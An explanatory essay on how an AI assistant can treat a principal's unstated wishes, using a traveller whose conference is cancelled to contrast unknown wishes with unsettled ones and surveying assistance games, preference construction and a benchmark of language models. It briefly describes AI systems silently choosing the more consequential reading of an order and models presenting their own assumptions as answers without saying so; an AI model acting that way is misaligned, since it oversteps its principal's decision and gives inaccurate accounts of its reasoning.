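# Unknown or unsettled: how an AI assistant should treat what its principal would have wanted

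## Two ways a wish can be missing

An AI assistant is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks such as sorting mail, booking travel or editing files for a person or organisation, called its principal. The term comes from economics, where a principal (an employer, say) relies on an agent (an employee) to pursue the principal's ends. No principal foresees everything, so an assistant regularly meets cases its instructions don't cover. It must then go by a hypothetical wish, meaning what the principal would have wanted had they considered the case. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much AI safety research treats people's preferences as a target that a system infers from behaviour or feedback and then optimises for. This assumes that there is a preference to infer. Philosophers who work on vagueness and on conditional sentences have long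 disputed whether there always is.

Mara is on a long flight to a conference, and the organisers have just cancelled it. Her assistant can change her bookings, but she left no instructions for a cancellation. The assistant has four options. The table shows how much each is worth to her, out of 10, first if she would want to go home and then if she would want to stay.

| What the assistant does | If she would want to go home | If she would want to stay |
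|---|---|---|
| Book the flight home | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the trip as a holiday | 0 | 10 |
| Buy a changeable ticket | 7 | 7 |
| Do nothing until she lands | 5 | 5 |

The changeable ticket costs more than an ordinary one and is never the best choice, but it keeps both plans possible. Doing nothing does too, except that seats and rooms may sell out in the meantime. The numbers don't show what would make one of the two columns the right one.

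### The two readings

We can't judge whether "she would have wanted to go home" is true until we specify when she would have wanted this and what she would have known. The substituted judgment standard in medical ethics has the same problem. Under this standard, a relative or doctor makes the decision that an incompetent patient would have made if competent. *What the patient would have decided* criticises it as indeterminate in content because it does not specify how competent the imagined patient should be. Here, the question about Mara is what she would want if she learned of the cancellation now, awake and with the same facts as her assistant.

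On the hidden-fact reading, that question already has an answer while Mara is asleep in her seat, but the assistant does not know it. From her calendar and earlier trips, it might put the probability that she would want to go home at 60%, much as a doctor puts a probability on a diagnosis before the test comes back. It can then weight the two columns by these probabilities. The flight home is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the holiday 4, the changeable ticket 7 and doing nothing 5. Better evidence would move the 60% towards 0 or 100%.

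On the no-fact reading, everything true of Mara, including her habits, her tastes, her plans for the week and all she has ever said, is consistent both with her wanting to go home and with her wanting to stay. The assistant could not settle the question with a perfect record of her life, nor could Mara with a perfect memory. Since there is no fact about which she wants, the 60% is not the probability of anything.

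The standard example of a "would have" question that the facts may not settle involves two composers. Bizet was French and Verdi Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or Verdi French? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* describes two responses. David Lewis held that neither claim is true. Robert Stalnaker held that such sentences depend on a vague notion of similarity. On one way of making it precise, Bizet would have been Italian, on another, Verdi would have been French, and every way makes one or the other true. The two philosophers disagree about logic, but neither supposes that historians could discover the answer. On the no-fact reading, the same is true of some of Mara's hypothetical wishes.

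Philosophers call the hidden-fact case epistemic uncertainty and the no-fact case metaphysical indeterminacy. The AI literature uses different terms. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) uses "epistemic indeterminacy" for gaps in the stated preferences and "structural indeterminacy" for problems that have no solution under the usual rules for combining several people's preferences. Neither term describes the no-fact case, in which there is no fact about what a single person would have wanted.

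### Assistance games and admissible completions

Computer scientists have formalized the hidden-fact reading as an assistance game, a model in which an assistant serves a person whose goals it does not know and must learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game for two players, a "human or principal" and a robot, who act in the same world and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for what the human wants. A random draw fixes θ before play begins. Both players know the odds, but only the human sees the result. The robot earns more by learning about θ, so it has reason to watch the human and ask questions, and the human has reason to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that the two can play optimally with strategies that depend only on the current state of the world and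 the robot's current belief about θ. Mara's assistant would therefore need only a figure like 60% and the table.

Their own small example includes an option much like the changeable ticket. A robot making office supplies for someone can produce 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. The reward for $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, with θ between 0 and 1. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. A robot that must act on its average estimate of θ does best with the mixed batch when that estimate lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and with 90 of one item otherwise.

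Assistants built on language models can work the same way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let θ be an intent written in ordinary language. A language model proposes several candidate intents and weights each by how well it fits the conversation so far. For Mara, the procedure might return "wants to go home" with weight 0.6 and "wants to stay" with weight 0.4. It would return weights on the no-fact reading too, because it does not check whether there is an intent for the candidates to match.

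The game assumes that Mara's wish exists, as the hidden-fact reading does, and also that she knows it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states that the human knows the objective and the robot at first does not. But Mara has never thought about a cancellation, and even if there is a fact about what she would want, she might need a few minutes to discover it. Other variants relax other assumptions. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the preference may change from one round to the next, but the human still has exactly one preference per round for the assistant to miss.

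The no-fact reading calls for a different tool, the admissible completion: one full way of filling in the principal's wishes that fits everything true of them. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, use completions to decide when an assistant may act on partly known preferences. They write $P$ for the preferences it has observed and $\mathrm{Comp}(P)$ for the complete rankings consistent with $P$. With the goal and the constraints held fixed, each complete ranking $p$ yields a set $\Gamma(p)$ of acceptable actions. The assistant may act without a question when at least one action belongs to every such set:

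$$\bigcap_{p \in \mathrm{Comp}(P)} \Gamma(p) \neq \emptyset$$

In their example, a group is choosing an apartment and one comparison between apartments is still open. If the same apartment comes out best whichever way that comparison goes, the group doesn't need to settle it. Mara's preferences also have two possible completions, but the flight home is best on one and the holiday is best on the other. If only the best action counts as acceptable, the two sets of acceptable actions don't overlap, so under the rule the assistant should ask. The changeable ticket is in neither set because it is second best on both completions.

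A set of completions fits either reading. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, calls completions "sharpenings" and distinguishes the two readings by what they say about the sharpenings in the set. Someone who thinks vagueness is a kind of ignorance believes that exactly one sharpening is correct and that we cannot tell which, while someone who believes in real indeterminacy accepts the same candidates but holds that the facts do not pick out any one of them. Two designers could thus agree on every row and column of Mara's table and on the list of completions, and still disagree about whether a 60% belongs at the head of a column.

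Williams shows why this matters with a thought experiment from Peter van Inwagen. A man called Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet, from which a man called Omega will emerge. Alpha cares only about himself. A broker offers him an investment that would make Omega rich but require Alpha to give up his last party. In one version, there is a 50% probability that Alpha survives as Omega. Investing is worth +100 to Alpha if he survives and −100 if he does not, while refusing is worth +10 and −90. The expected values are 0 and −40, so he should invest. In the other version, the machine alters Alpha so that it is indeterminate whether he is Omega. Williams keeps the same four values but removes the 50% probability. Alpha now knows only that it is indeterminate which column of the table describes him, and Williams concludes that the table no longer comes with a rule for combining the values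 in each row. Mara's table also lacks such a rule on the no-fact reading.

An assistant could still report the 60% as a share of completions, which complicates the claim that it is then a probability of nothing. Williams points out that a claim true on six out of ten sharpenings may be called true to degree 0.6, and that such degrees obey the same arithmetic as probabilities. But the figure would depend on how somebody chose to count. Mara has two completions in the table, so "home" gets 50%. If "stay" is split into staying in the city and going to the coast, "home" drops to a third, although nothing about Mara has changed. Williams allows the sharpenings to be weighted instead of just counted, but then the weights need a source.

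The other complication involves a fair coin that nobody ever flips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most speakers judge it 50% likely that the coin would have landed heads if someone had flipped it. Few of them can believe that the coin carries a record of how it would have landed, but the number seems right because flips of fair coins have a known chance of landing heads. An assistant could similarly have a good estimate of how often Mara says "home" when someone wakes her with news like this. That would give a reasonable probability of what she would answer. Whether it is also a probability of what she wants now depends on whether her answer would report a wish she already has or form a new one.

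### Conditions that look the same from outside

In several other conditions an assistant also has no instruction, and from where it stands they are easy to confuse with Mara's.

The most common case is a wish that the principal holds but has not stated. Suppose Mara thought about a cancellation before she left, decided she would fly straight back, and told nobody. Her wish is real and settled, but the assistant does not know it. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that omissions are not random and that we often leave out what seems obvious to us, even where an assistant could reasonably read the request in several ways. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) imagines a head of state who tells an AI system to write to the defence ministry but does not specify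 whether the action is to be preparatory or executive, because the distinction is obvious to the speaker. The system picks the more consequential reading, and nothing in the exchange shows that it made a choice. The head of state had one reading in mind, and a single question would have revealed which.

Indifference is also a settled state. If Mara is indifferent, she finds going home and staying on holiday equally good, and an assistant could learn that. Philosophers use a small improvement to tell indifference apart from incomparability. If the two plans were equally good to Mara, adding a free seat upgrade to the flight home would make her prefer going home. If she still has no preference, the plans are incomparable, meaning that she prefers neither but they are not equally good either. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies this test to a student of Sartre's who must choose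 between fighting for Free France and caring for his mother, and who would stay torn even if his contribution to the fight were slightly larger. Wang argues that more information would not help him, since he could know exactly what each choice would bring and still not know how to weigh them. Mara's case resembles another of Wang's examples, the choice between a holiday in Lisbon, which has lower prices, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí. In that case, picking arbitrarily seems fine.

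Wang calls this relation "incommensurable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that some authors reserve that word for options that can be ranked but not measured on a common scale, so "incomparable" is the safer term. An assistance game with a single numerical reward cannot represent this relation, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore gives the robot a payoff with one number for each of several utilities.

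Incomparability differs only slightly from the no-fact reading. If home and holiday are incomparable for Mara, it is false that she prefers either. If her preference is indeterminate, "she prefers home" is true on some completions of her preferences and false on others. According to *The small improvement argument* (2008), the seat upgrade doesn't distinguish these two states, because vagueness in "better than" would also leave her without a preference after the upgrade. In both cases, there is no preference between the two plans for the assistant to estimate.

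Mara can have settled wishes on some questions even if she has none on others. The changeable ticket scores 7 in both columns and doing nothing scores 5, so she would prefer the ticket to nothing on either completion, and that preference holds on both readings. The no-fact reading applies to particular questions about a particular person, so a designer can accept it for home versus holiday and still treat Mara's budget or her dislike of night flights as ordinary facts to look up.

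The hardest wish to place is one that forms when somebody asks. Mara reads "Home, or stay on?" and writes back "Home". She may have found a wish she already had, or the question may have produced one. *DimSteer* (2026), a system that gives writers controls for the style of a machine-written draft, draws on both possibilities. Its designers cite the psychologist Paul Slovic for the view that people frequently construct their preferences on the spot from the options in front of them, and they also expect that a writer may recognise a wish for a warmer message once a control for warmth is visible. *Beyond expert users* (2026) rejects the assumption that users can answer any question from the start, and models preferences that develop during a conversation. The model still gives each user a target item from the outset that determines what the user will come to prefer, so there is a hidden fact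 behind the developing preferences. On the no-fact reading, there need be no such item. Mara's "Home" gives the assistant a wish to follow from then on, but it does not show that an assistant that had booked the holiday an hour earlier got anything wrong.

The readings may lead to different advice on three decisions. The first is whether to ask Mara. On the hidden-fact reading, a question is useful for its value of information, which is how much better the assistant expects to do with an answer than without one. On the no-fact reading, the question may invite her to make up her mind. The second decision is whether to hedge, which here means buying the ticket that does fairly well whichever wish turns out to hold. The third is what to disclose, since Mara will want to know when she lands whether the assistant guessed what she wanted or chose for her.

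## Reasons for each reading, and whether a designer can ignore the difference

Designers of Mara's assistant would not have to choose between the two readings if both led to the same action in all three decisions. Many would also avoid the question by forecasting what Mara would say if asked, without trying to settle what her inner state is. This works for much of what an assistant does, but we need the reasons for each reading to see where it fails.

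### Why there may be a fact to find

People often know at once what they would have wanted. Suppose a flight attendant wakes Mara with the news and she thinks "home, obviously" without deliberating. If asked, she would say she'd have given the same answer an hour earlier. The natural explanation is that she had the wish before the attendant spoke. Her quick answer doesn't prove this, since a bad mood or the attendant's sympathetic tone could also produce one. But it would be strange to insist that every such wish forms in the half second before the person reports it.

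Mara may be disposed, because of how she is now, to want to go home on hearing of a cancellation, even though she had never thought about one. A sugar lump is likewise soluble because of how it is made, even if nobody ever drops it in tea. A defender of the no-fact reading therefore needs a reason to think that Mara lacks such a disposition or has several that conflict, beyond the fact that she never considered the case.

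Predictions of wishes also succeed. People order dinner for their partners and secretaries move meetings for their bosses, and mostly nobody complains. Hidden wishes would explain this, but so would consistent ways of deciding. If Mara makes up her mind from the same considerations in the same way each time, a friend can learn the pattern even though none of her answers exists in advance. Successful prediction is therefore evidence that Mara decides consistently, which is a weaker claim than that she has a wish for every case.

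Designers have another motive for adopting the hidden-fact reading, because a probability over wishes gives them a complete method. Let $p$ be the probability that Mara would want to go home. The flight home is then worth $10p$, the holiday $10(1-p)$ and the changeable ticket 7, so the assistant should book the flight when $p$ is above 70%, the holiday when it is below 30%, and the ticket in between. New evidence changes $p$, and the assistant always knows what to do next. Critics of the standard theory of choice have no method this tidy, and behavioural economists among them have conceded that a list of a theory's failures is not an alternative theory. But this is only a reason to want the hidden-fact reading to be true, since the arithmetic works equally well when there is no fact for $p$ to be the probability of.

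Some philosophers think there is a fact about what Mara would have wanted even if nobody, including Mara, could ever discover it. Their argument starts with vague words. Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, hold that there is an exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, and that we can't know it. If the cut-off were one hair lower, we would use the word in almost exactly the same way and make the same judgments, so anyone who judged a case at the very edge correctly would be right by luck. Applied to Mara, the view is that there is an exact point at which her attachments add up to wanting to go home, and that she is on one side of it.

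This makes the 60% meaningful again, as the probability of a fact, but we have to believe in a fact that we can't trace to anything Mara has said, done or felt. The designer also has a practical problem, because in a borderline case no evidence would ever settle the question, so nobody can check the assistant's number against the fact.

### Why there may be nothing to find

A machine's programmers could write its goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, in one place in its code. An engineer could then read the goal before the machine did anything and work out what it implies for a case that never came up. The θ in an assistance game is a goal of this kind. People don't seem to have one. They have habits, resolutions they only partly keep, and conflicting desires, and somebody has to specify how to get from these to "what she would have wanted".

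Idealising subjectivism is the most determined philosophical attempt to do so. On this view, what is good for a person depends on what an improved version of them would want. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, illustrates the motive with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man wants to drink from a glass that he believes contains gin, but it contains petrol. We go by what he would want if he knew. Asking what Mara would want if she heard of the cancellation is a small correction of the same kind.

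Such corrections remove options, like the glass of petrol, but Horne points out that they also add them. Someone who has never heard of kiwi fruit may have a reason to try it, because they would love it. Similarly, Mara may never have heard of the coast an hour from the conference city. If we count everything she would want if she were properly acquainted with it, there are a great many improved versions of Mara.

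Horne's main example is a woman called Greenie, who wants health, good company and an interesting life, and above all wants to protect the environment. An improved Greenie might be a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or a green-technology banker. If only her own desires can rule out a life, she might also be a contented eco-terrorist. Perhaps one improved self can consider all these lives and find them equally attractive, in which case it has no advice to give. Or perhaps no single self can consider them all, in which case there are several improved selves, and some would be horrified by others.

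Horne thinks we cannot break the tie by picking the improved self closest to the actual person. It is unclear whether closeness should depend on how many of her desires survive, how strong they are or how long she has had them, and several selves may be equally close anyway. The more serious objection is that we idealise because the actual person is often mistaken, so resemblance to her is an odd reason to give an improved self authority.

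Some people drawn to this view think the choice of procedure is also a problem. The obvious procedure is to give Mara full information, but the order in which she learns things may matter. If she reads her sister's message before the weather forecast for the coast, she may reach a different decision than if she reads the forecast first, even though she ends up knowing the same things. No amount of information will settle how much weight she gives to rest and how much to being at home, either. We could go by how Mara thinks she ought to decide, but she may be torn about that too, or her view may change with her mood. We could go by how an improved Mara would think she ought to decide, but that is circular, and almost any procedure would pass the test, since people who have been successfully brainwashed tend to approve of the brainwashing. Even the time allowed for reflection is arbitrary.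 Mara might say "home" after five minutes and "stay" after a night's sleep, and we could always give her another night.

Defenders have two replies. The first is that most ways of informing Mara and letting her think may lead to the same answer. Nobody has shown this in general, but it could be true for a particular person and question. The second is to accept some vagueness. Some men are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly where baldness starts. Similarly, the improved Maras may disagree about some things, but none of them wants the assistant to cancel the trip and spend the refund on something she has no use for. A designer can therefore treat some questions as settled, but not the choice between home and holiday.

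How far this applies to an assistant depends on the size of the question. Horne mostly discusses careers and whole lives, and thinks it sensible to flip a coin between two equally appealing cereals. Mara needs very little improving, since she only has to be awake and know what her assistant knows. The number of improved selves grows much faster when an assistant manages someone's savings for thirty years than when it rebooks a flight.

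Horne's own solution also reintroduces a hidden fact. He considers letting a person's improved selves vote, and expects that some voting rule would always produce a winner, but objects that hardly anyone could work out the result or would feel moved by it. He prefers a kind of trusteeship, in which a person should do what one improved self would want, the one her actual self would choose to trust if she could see them all. He adds that this requires her actual self to make a determinate choice. Anyone who doubts that there is a fact about whether Mara would want to go home will surely doubt that there is a fact about which of a thousand improved selves she would trust.

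Psychologists reach a similar doubt by asking people questions. Researchers in survey research, attitude research, economics and the study of decisions disagree about how much of an answer people have before they are asked. At one extreme, researchers assume that people have articulated values, with an answer ready for any question. At the other, they assume that people have only a few basic values, from which they must build an answer to anything specific. Fischhoff (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, is close to the second extreme. He says that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations and must construct specific preferences from whatever cues are available.

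Decision researchers like to introduce this idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as they are, the second calls them as he sees them, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. An assistant with its 60% estimate is like the second umpire. But if Mara has only basic values, she is like the third on some questions, because she has no preference until she decides.

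The evidence that people construct preferences when asked is that their answers depend on how they are asked, when they shouldn't. In a preference reversal, people rank two options one way when they choose between them and the other way when they put a price on each. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, asks in what sense preferences exist if different procedures produce different orderings. The question also matters to governments, because some studies value wetlands or clean groundwater by asking the public. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, contrast the reversals with the classical assumption that people already hold an underlying value that the survey measures. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, describe measuring preferences as closer to building them than to uncovering them.

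A defender of hidden facts can answer that two thermometers may also disagree, and we don't conclude that the room has no temperature. That is a fair reply, because reversals show that at least one way of asking distorts the answer, not that there was no preference to distort. But we have independent ways to find out which thermometer is faulty, while the only check on one way of asking about a preference is usually another way of asking. So the reversals don't refute the hidden-fact reading, but they make it harder to say what a hidden wish is when we can't identify any answer as the accurate one.

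Walasek and Brown (2023) give a reason to doubt the numbers in Mara's table. They assume, as Marx did, that the uses of different goods have no common measure, and they link this to people's inconsistent choices. If they are right, the "7 out of 10" for a changeable ticket comes from the designer, whichever reading of the columns is true.

Both assumptions about values cause problems when they are wrong. A researcher who wrongly assumes articulated values reads too much into what people say. An assistant that makes this mistake takes Mara's sleepy "home, I suppose" as a standing wish and sends her straight home from every cancelled event for the next five years. Wrongly assuming basic values leads a researcher to read too little into what people say. When Mara says "home" and means it, an assistant that makes this mistake treats her answer as provisional, lists considerations and asks whether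 she has thought about the coast. She may end up less sure of something she already knew.

### What the logic leaves open

The meaning of "would have" doesn't decide the matter. Stalnaker's logic seems to favor hidden facts, because it makes it a law that either Mara would have wanted to go home or she would not have. But he lets similarity be vague, as with Bizet and Verdi, so the law can hold even when nothing settles which. To get a hidden fact in such a case, we would have to add, as an epistemicist would, that one way of making similarity precise is the correct one. Lewis rejects the law, but his account still gives plenty of ordinary hidden facts, because the claim that Mara would have wanted to go home is true whenever she wants to go home in all the most similar situations in which she hears the news. So on both theories, a lot depends on a question about Mara, namely whether she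 wants the same thing in all those situations.

### Forecasting her answer instead

A designer may accept all of this and still think that the difference doesn't matter in practice. They might say that the assistant should set aside what Mara wants and forecast whether she would reply "home" if it sent her a certain message now. When the assistant does send such messages, it can record the replies, and over many principals the designer can check whether forecasts of 60% come true six times out of ten. The probability then makes sense on both readings, as it does for the fair coin that nobody flips. The changeable ticket still wins by 7 to 6, and the assistant buys it whether what Mara wants is unknown or unsettled.

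For much of an assistant's work, a designer can ignore the difference. If Mara would ask for an aisle seat however anyone put the question, the assistant can book one, and it doesn't matter whether it has discovered a wish or predicted a reply. Forecasts are also what an assistant needs when it plans to ask and only wants to prepare. If 60% of people like Mara reply "home" when asked on landing, it makes sense to hold both a seat on the evening flight and a hotel room, provided the assistant can release both for free.

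A problem arises when the reply depends on the wording of the message. The table below uses invented figures to show why this matters; later sections cover the experiments. For each of three wordings, the table gives the forecast and the resulting value of every option except doing nothing, which is always worth 5.

| Message to Mara | Chance that she replies in favour of home | Flight home | Holiday | Changeable ticket |
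|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Home, or stay on?" | 60% | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| "Shall I get you home?" | 75% | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| "You have the week free. Stay on?" | 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7 |

All three forecasts may be perfectly accurate about the messages they concern, yet each leads to a different booking, so the designer can't choose a row by comparing the forecasts' accuracy.

A designer who believes in hidden wishes can explain all three rows by supposing that 60% of people in Mara's position want to go home, that everyone answers the first message truthfully, and that the other two messages are leading questions. When the assistant offers to get them home, everyone who wants to go accepts, and so do 37.5% of those who would rather stay, which gives 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75. When it suggests staying on, only five in twelve of those who want to go home still say so, which gives 0.6 × 5/12 = 0.25. All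 three rows are then consistent with 60% wanting to go home, so the assistant buys the ticket.

On the no-fact reading, the same three figures describe three occasions on which people made up their minds, and there is no true share to recover. The designer could average the rows, which gives about 53% and again favors the ticket, but adding a fourth message would change the average. They could insist on the neutral wording, but then they have to explain what makes it neutral. It might be neutral because it names both options, or because Mara would accept it as a fair way to put the question, but not because it brings out the real wish. These are reasonable standards, and Payne and colleagues propose a "building code" for constructing preferences well. They also say that the code must be sensitive to whether the purpose is design or prediction, whereas the designer who called the difference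 idle had hoped to need only prediction.

Whoever writes the message can influence the reply. Fischhoff notes that the cues people use to build their preferences may come from a world that is indifferent, helpful or manipulative. A hotel chain that supplied Mara's assistant would prefer one row in that table, and could act on that preference while still forecasting her replies honestly. A similar problem arises if the principal is a company, since its answer may depend on which manager reads the message.

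The readings also differ in how they can justify the 10s in the table. On the hidden-fact reading, the flight home is worth 10 because it gives Mara something she wants. If she has no such wish and nobody sends the message, it is hard to see why a reply she never gave should make the flight worth 10. Forecasting how pleased she will be afterwards may not help, because people often come to like what they have got, and Mara might be delighted with either plan once it was under way. The flight and the holiday would then both score close to 10, the sensible ticket would score lower, and nothing about Mara would decide between the flight and the holiday.

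Finally, a forecast of a decision can't replace the decision. If the assistant is 95% sure that Mara would agree to give £500 to charity in her mother's name, it still doesn't have her agreement. Deciding also changes the person who decides. Horne argues that once someone chooses one of her possible improved selves and starts to invest in that life, her wishes next month grow out of the commitment. If Mara decides to go home, she tells her family, turns down a dinner invitation and starts to look forward to her own bed. A correct forecast of her reply causes none of this.

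The hidden-fact reading weakens this last objection but doesn't remove it. If Mara already wants to go home, an assistant that acts on a good estimate is at least carrying out her wish, even if it lacks permission. If there is no fact about what she wants, the assistant has made the choice itself, and a forecast of 95% doesn't change that. The designer who called the difference idle is right that, in Mara's case with the neutral message, the assistant buys the same ticket tonight on either reading. But the difference matters the next morning, when the assistant has to record what it has learned about her and tell her what it did.

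### Gaps of both kinds

Most of the evidence for the two readings concerns different questions, so we don't have to choose one reading for all of them. Quick recognition and successful prediction are typical of familiar matters, such as what Mara eats and where she sits. People are most likely to have unformed or inconsistent values when an issue is complicated and new to them. A mixed position, in which a principal has wishes about only some of the matters their instructions leave out, fits this evidence better than either reading alone.

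*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) suggests one way this could happen. It studies values that people say they would never trade for anything else, such as the view that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old-growth forest. Asking subjects to think of counterexamples had some effect, so even values that sounded absolute were partly open. Baron and Leshner take a middle view, that people construct values as they construct concepts and can do it well or badly. Someone with the concept of a chair is sure about most of the furniture in a house but may be unable to say whether a tree stump with a cushion on it is one. The same could be true of Mara, who is sure about night flights but has no answer about a free week in a strange city.

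If Mara has to build her answer, she can still do it well or badly, even with no hidden fact for the answer to match. This addresses a designer's fear that without such a fact anything goes. She will do it better when she is awake, knows what each plan costs and isn't reading a message from someone who sells hotel rooms.

A single gap can also be partly unknown and partly unsettled. Suppose that Mara's son plays in a final on Saturday and that she would never miss it. That fact, which the assistant can perhaps find in her calendar, rules out a holiday through the weekend. Whether she would want to spend Thursday and Friday at the coast may remain unsettled even after the assistant has found every such fact. It should look for these facts first, since they may leave it with less to choose, or with nothing.

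The mixed position makes the designer's calculation harder, because they will often be unsure which kind of gap they are facing. Suppose the assistant thinks it 50% likely that Mara has a wish at all, and 60% likely that the wish, if there is one, is to go home. Then there is a 30% chance that she would want to go home, a 20% chance that she would want to stay, and a 50% chance that there is no fact about which she would want. The table has columns for the first two cases. The designer still has to say what a flight home is worth if she has no wish either way, and it would help to know how often a third column for that case is needed.

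## Telling an unknown wish from an unsettled one

So far Mara's assistant thinks it 50% likely that she has any wish about the free week. Four checks can change that estimate. The assistant can search her record for something that implies an answer, compare several predictions of what she would want, reword the question, and improve one of the plans slightly to see whether that settles the question. The checks run roughly from easiest to hardest, because her files are already at hand, while the last check works properly only when Mara is awake.

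### What her record implies

A record can settle a case that it never mentions. If Mara has written that she prefers trains to buses and buses to taxis, the assistant can infer that she prefers trains to taxis without asking. For the cancelled conference, it finds a complaint about hotel beds, a saved article about the coast and two earlier trips from which she flew home early. These are clues to whether she would want to go home or stay, but her statements don't imply either. An assistant that treats the clues as if they implied an answer will book the flight and skip the other checks.

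Language models often make this mistake. Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open-weight OSS-120B about invented rankings. The questions included where an item stands in someone's list, which of two items the person prefers, and how many people prefer one item to another. The researchers matched questions that the rankings answer with similar questions that the rankings leave open, and asked each model 30 questions of each type. The benchmark has 3,360 prompts, or 1,740 before changes of format. A model got an open question right only if it replied that the answer can't be determined.

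All four models did far worse on the open questions, with accuracy close to zero in several settings. They could read the lists, since they made almost no errors with up to 100 items when a question about one person's ranking had an answer. Counting a reply as correct if it stated that it was making an assumption barely changed the gap. The gap was smallest when an item was missing from a list and largest when nothing was missing but no answer followed. Mara's case is the harder kind, because the files are full but imply nothing about the week.

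When a ranking didn't settle a choice, the models tended to apply a rule of their own. Suppose Mara ranks four pleasures in this order: her own bed, the sea, a museum, a hotel breakfast. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have the bed and the breakfast or the sea and the museum, because she prefers the bed to the sea but the museum to the breakfast. On questions like this, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it contained only that item and the other bundle contained 20. They usually didn't mention that this was an assumption.

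Adding "if known" to a question, or offering "not enough information" among several answers, helped the models notice slightly more of the open cases on some tasks. But the multiple-choice format also led Claude-4.5-Sonnet to choose "not enough information" when the ranking did contain the answer. Worked examples and instructions not to assume anything did not help reliably. When the models could write and run code, they stopped making errors on long lists, but they got the open bundle and ranking questions wrong every time because they wrote their assumptions into the program. So a designer who wants this check should write the search for implications themselves, or at least make the assistant list the statements that lead to its answer. Newer models may do better, but the designer would need to test them.

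Hosseini and colleagues call these gaps in the stated rankings "epistemic indeterminacy". Many of the gaps hid a fact, because the researchers either drew a complete ranking at random and cut off its end or chose a set of comparisons to fit an underlying complete order. An unlisted item therefore had a place in the order that the model couldn't see. But the researchers generated rankings of single items only, so nothing fixed which bundle the imaginary person preferred. The correct reply is the same in both cases, so a perfect score would show that a model can tell when the stated rankings don't give an answer, but not that it can distinguish a hidden answer from one that doesn't exist.

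### Several predictions and several wordings

Once the assistant has exhausted the record, it can predict what Mara would want. Suppose it has three methods. One extrapolates from her past trips and gives an 80% chance that she would want to go home. Another looks at what similar travellers did and gives 60%. The third is a language model that reads her messages and gives 40%. The average is the familiar 60%, but how the assistant arrived at it matters a great deal.

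The designer should first test each method on questions that Mara has already answered and drop any that does badly, since a poor predictor can disagree with a good one about anything. Then they should give all the methods the same information. If the language model moves to 75% after seeing the past trips, much of the disagreement came from missing information. If the methods still disagree, they are weighing the same facts about Mara differently. That could be because the facts don't settle what she wants, or because they do and two of the three methods weigh them wrongly.

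Agreement between methods is easier to misread than disagreement. If three methods all give 97%, that is good evidence that Mara decides consistently, though not necessarily that she has a wish. If all three give 60%, that shows only that people like her are hard to predict. Methods can also agree because they share a tendency. The four models that preferred the bundle with the best single item came from three different developers, and a designer who queried them would have found that they nearly always agreed on questions with no answer. Agreement between four language models trained in similar ways is weaker evidence than agreement between a language model and a tally of Mara's past bookings.

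The third check is to reword the message and see how much the forecast changes. The forecasts for the three messages in the last section varied widely, at 60%, 75% and 25%. The forecasts that Mara would choose the aisle might be 97% for "Would you like an aisle seat?", 96% for "Aisle or window?" and 93% for "I've found you a lovely window seat". These are close together, so the assistant can book the aisle.

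But the forecast may also depend on how the designer instructs the forecasting model. Hosseini and colleagues found wording effects of this kind when they changed only the format of the question put to the model. The designer can separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the message by keeping the message to Mara fixed and rewriting only the instructions. If "Home, or stay on?" gives anything from 55% to 65% depending on the instructions, a five-point change between two messages means nothing, but the drop to 25% is probably due to the message. Someone who believes in hidden wishes can still attribute that drop to a leading question, so the check is more useful when the forecasts hold steady, as they do for the aisle seat.

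### A small refund on the flight home

Suppose Mara is awake and can't say which plan she prefers. Her assistant can run the small-improvement test with a £30 refund on the flight home instead of the seat upgrade. The refund is worth about 0.2 points on the table's scale. If she is still torn, the plans weren't equally good to her.

While Mara sleeps, the assistant can only forecast how the refund would change her reply, which is much less informative. If she has a definite wish that the assistant doesn't know, the refund raises the value of the flight home from 10 or 0 to 10.2 or 0.2. The flight is still better in one case and worse in the other, so the forecast stays at about 60%. The forecast also stays at about 60% if the plans are incomparable.

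| Mara's attitude to the two plans | Forecast of her reply after the refund | What she reports when awake |
|---|---|---|
| A strong wish for one of them, unknown to the assistant | Still about 60% "home" | The same preference with and without the refund |
| Equally good | Nearly 100% "home" | No preference, then the flight home |
| Incomparable, or no fact about which she prefers | Still about 60% "home" | No preference, even with the refund |

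If the assistant only forecasts the result of the test, it can rule out indifference, but it can't tell whether Mara has a wish it doesn't know or has no settled wish. It needs her own report to tell these apart, and even that doesn't distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy.

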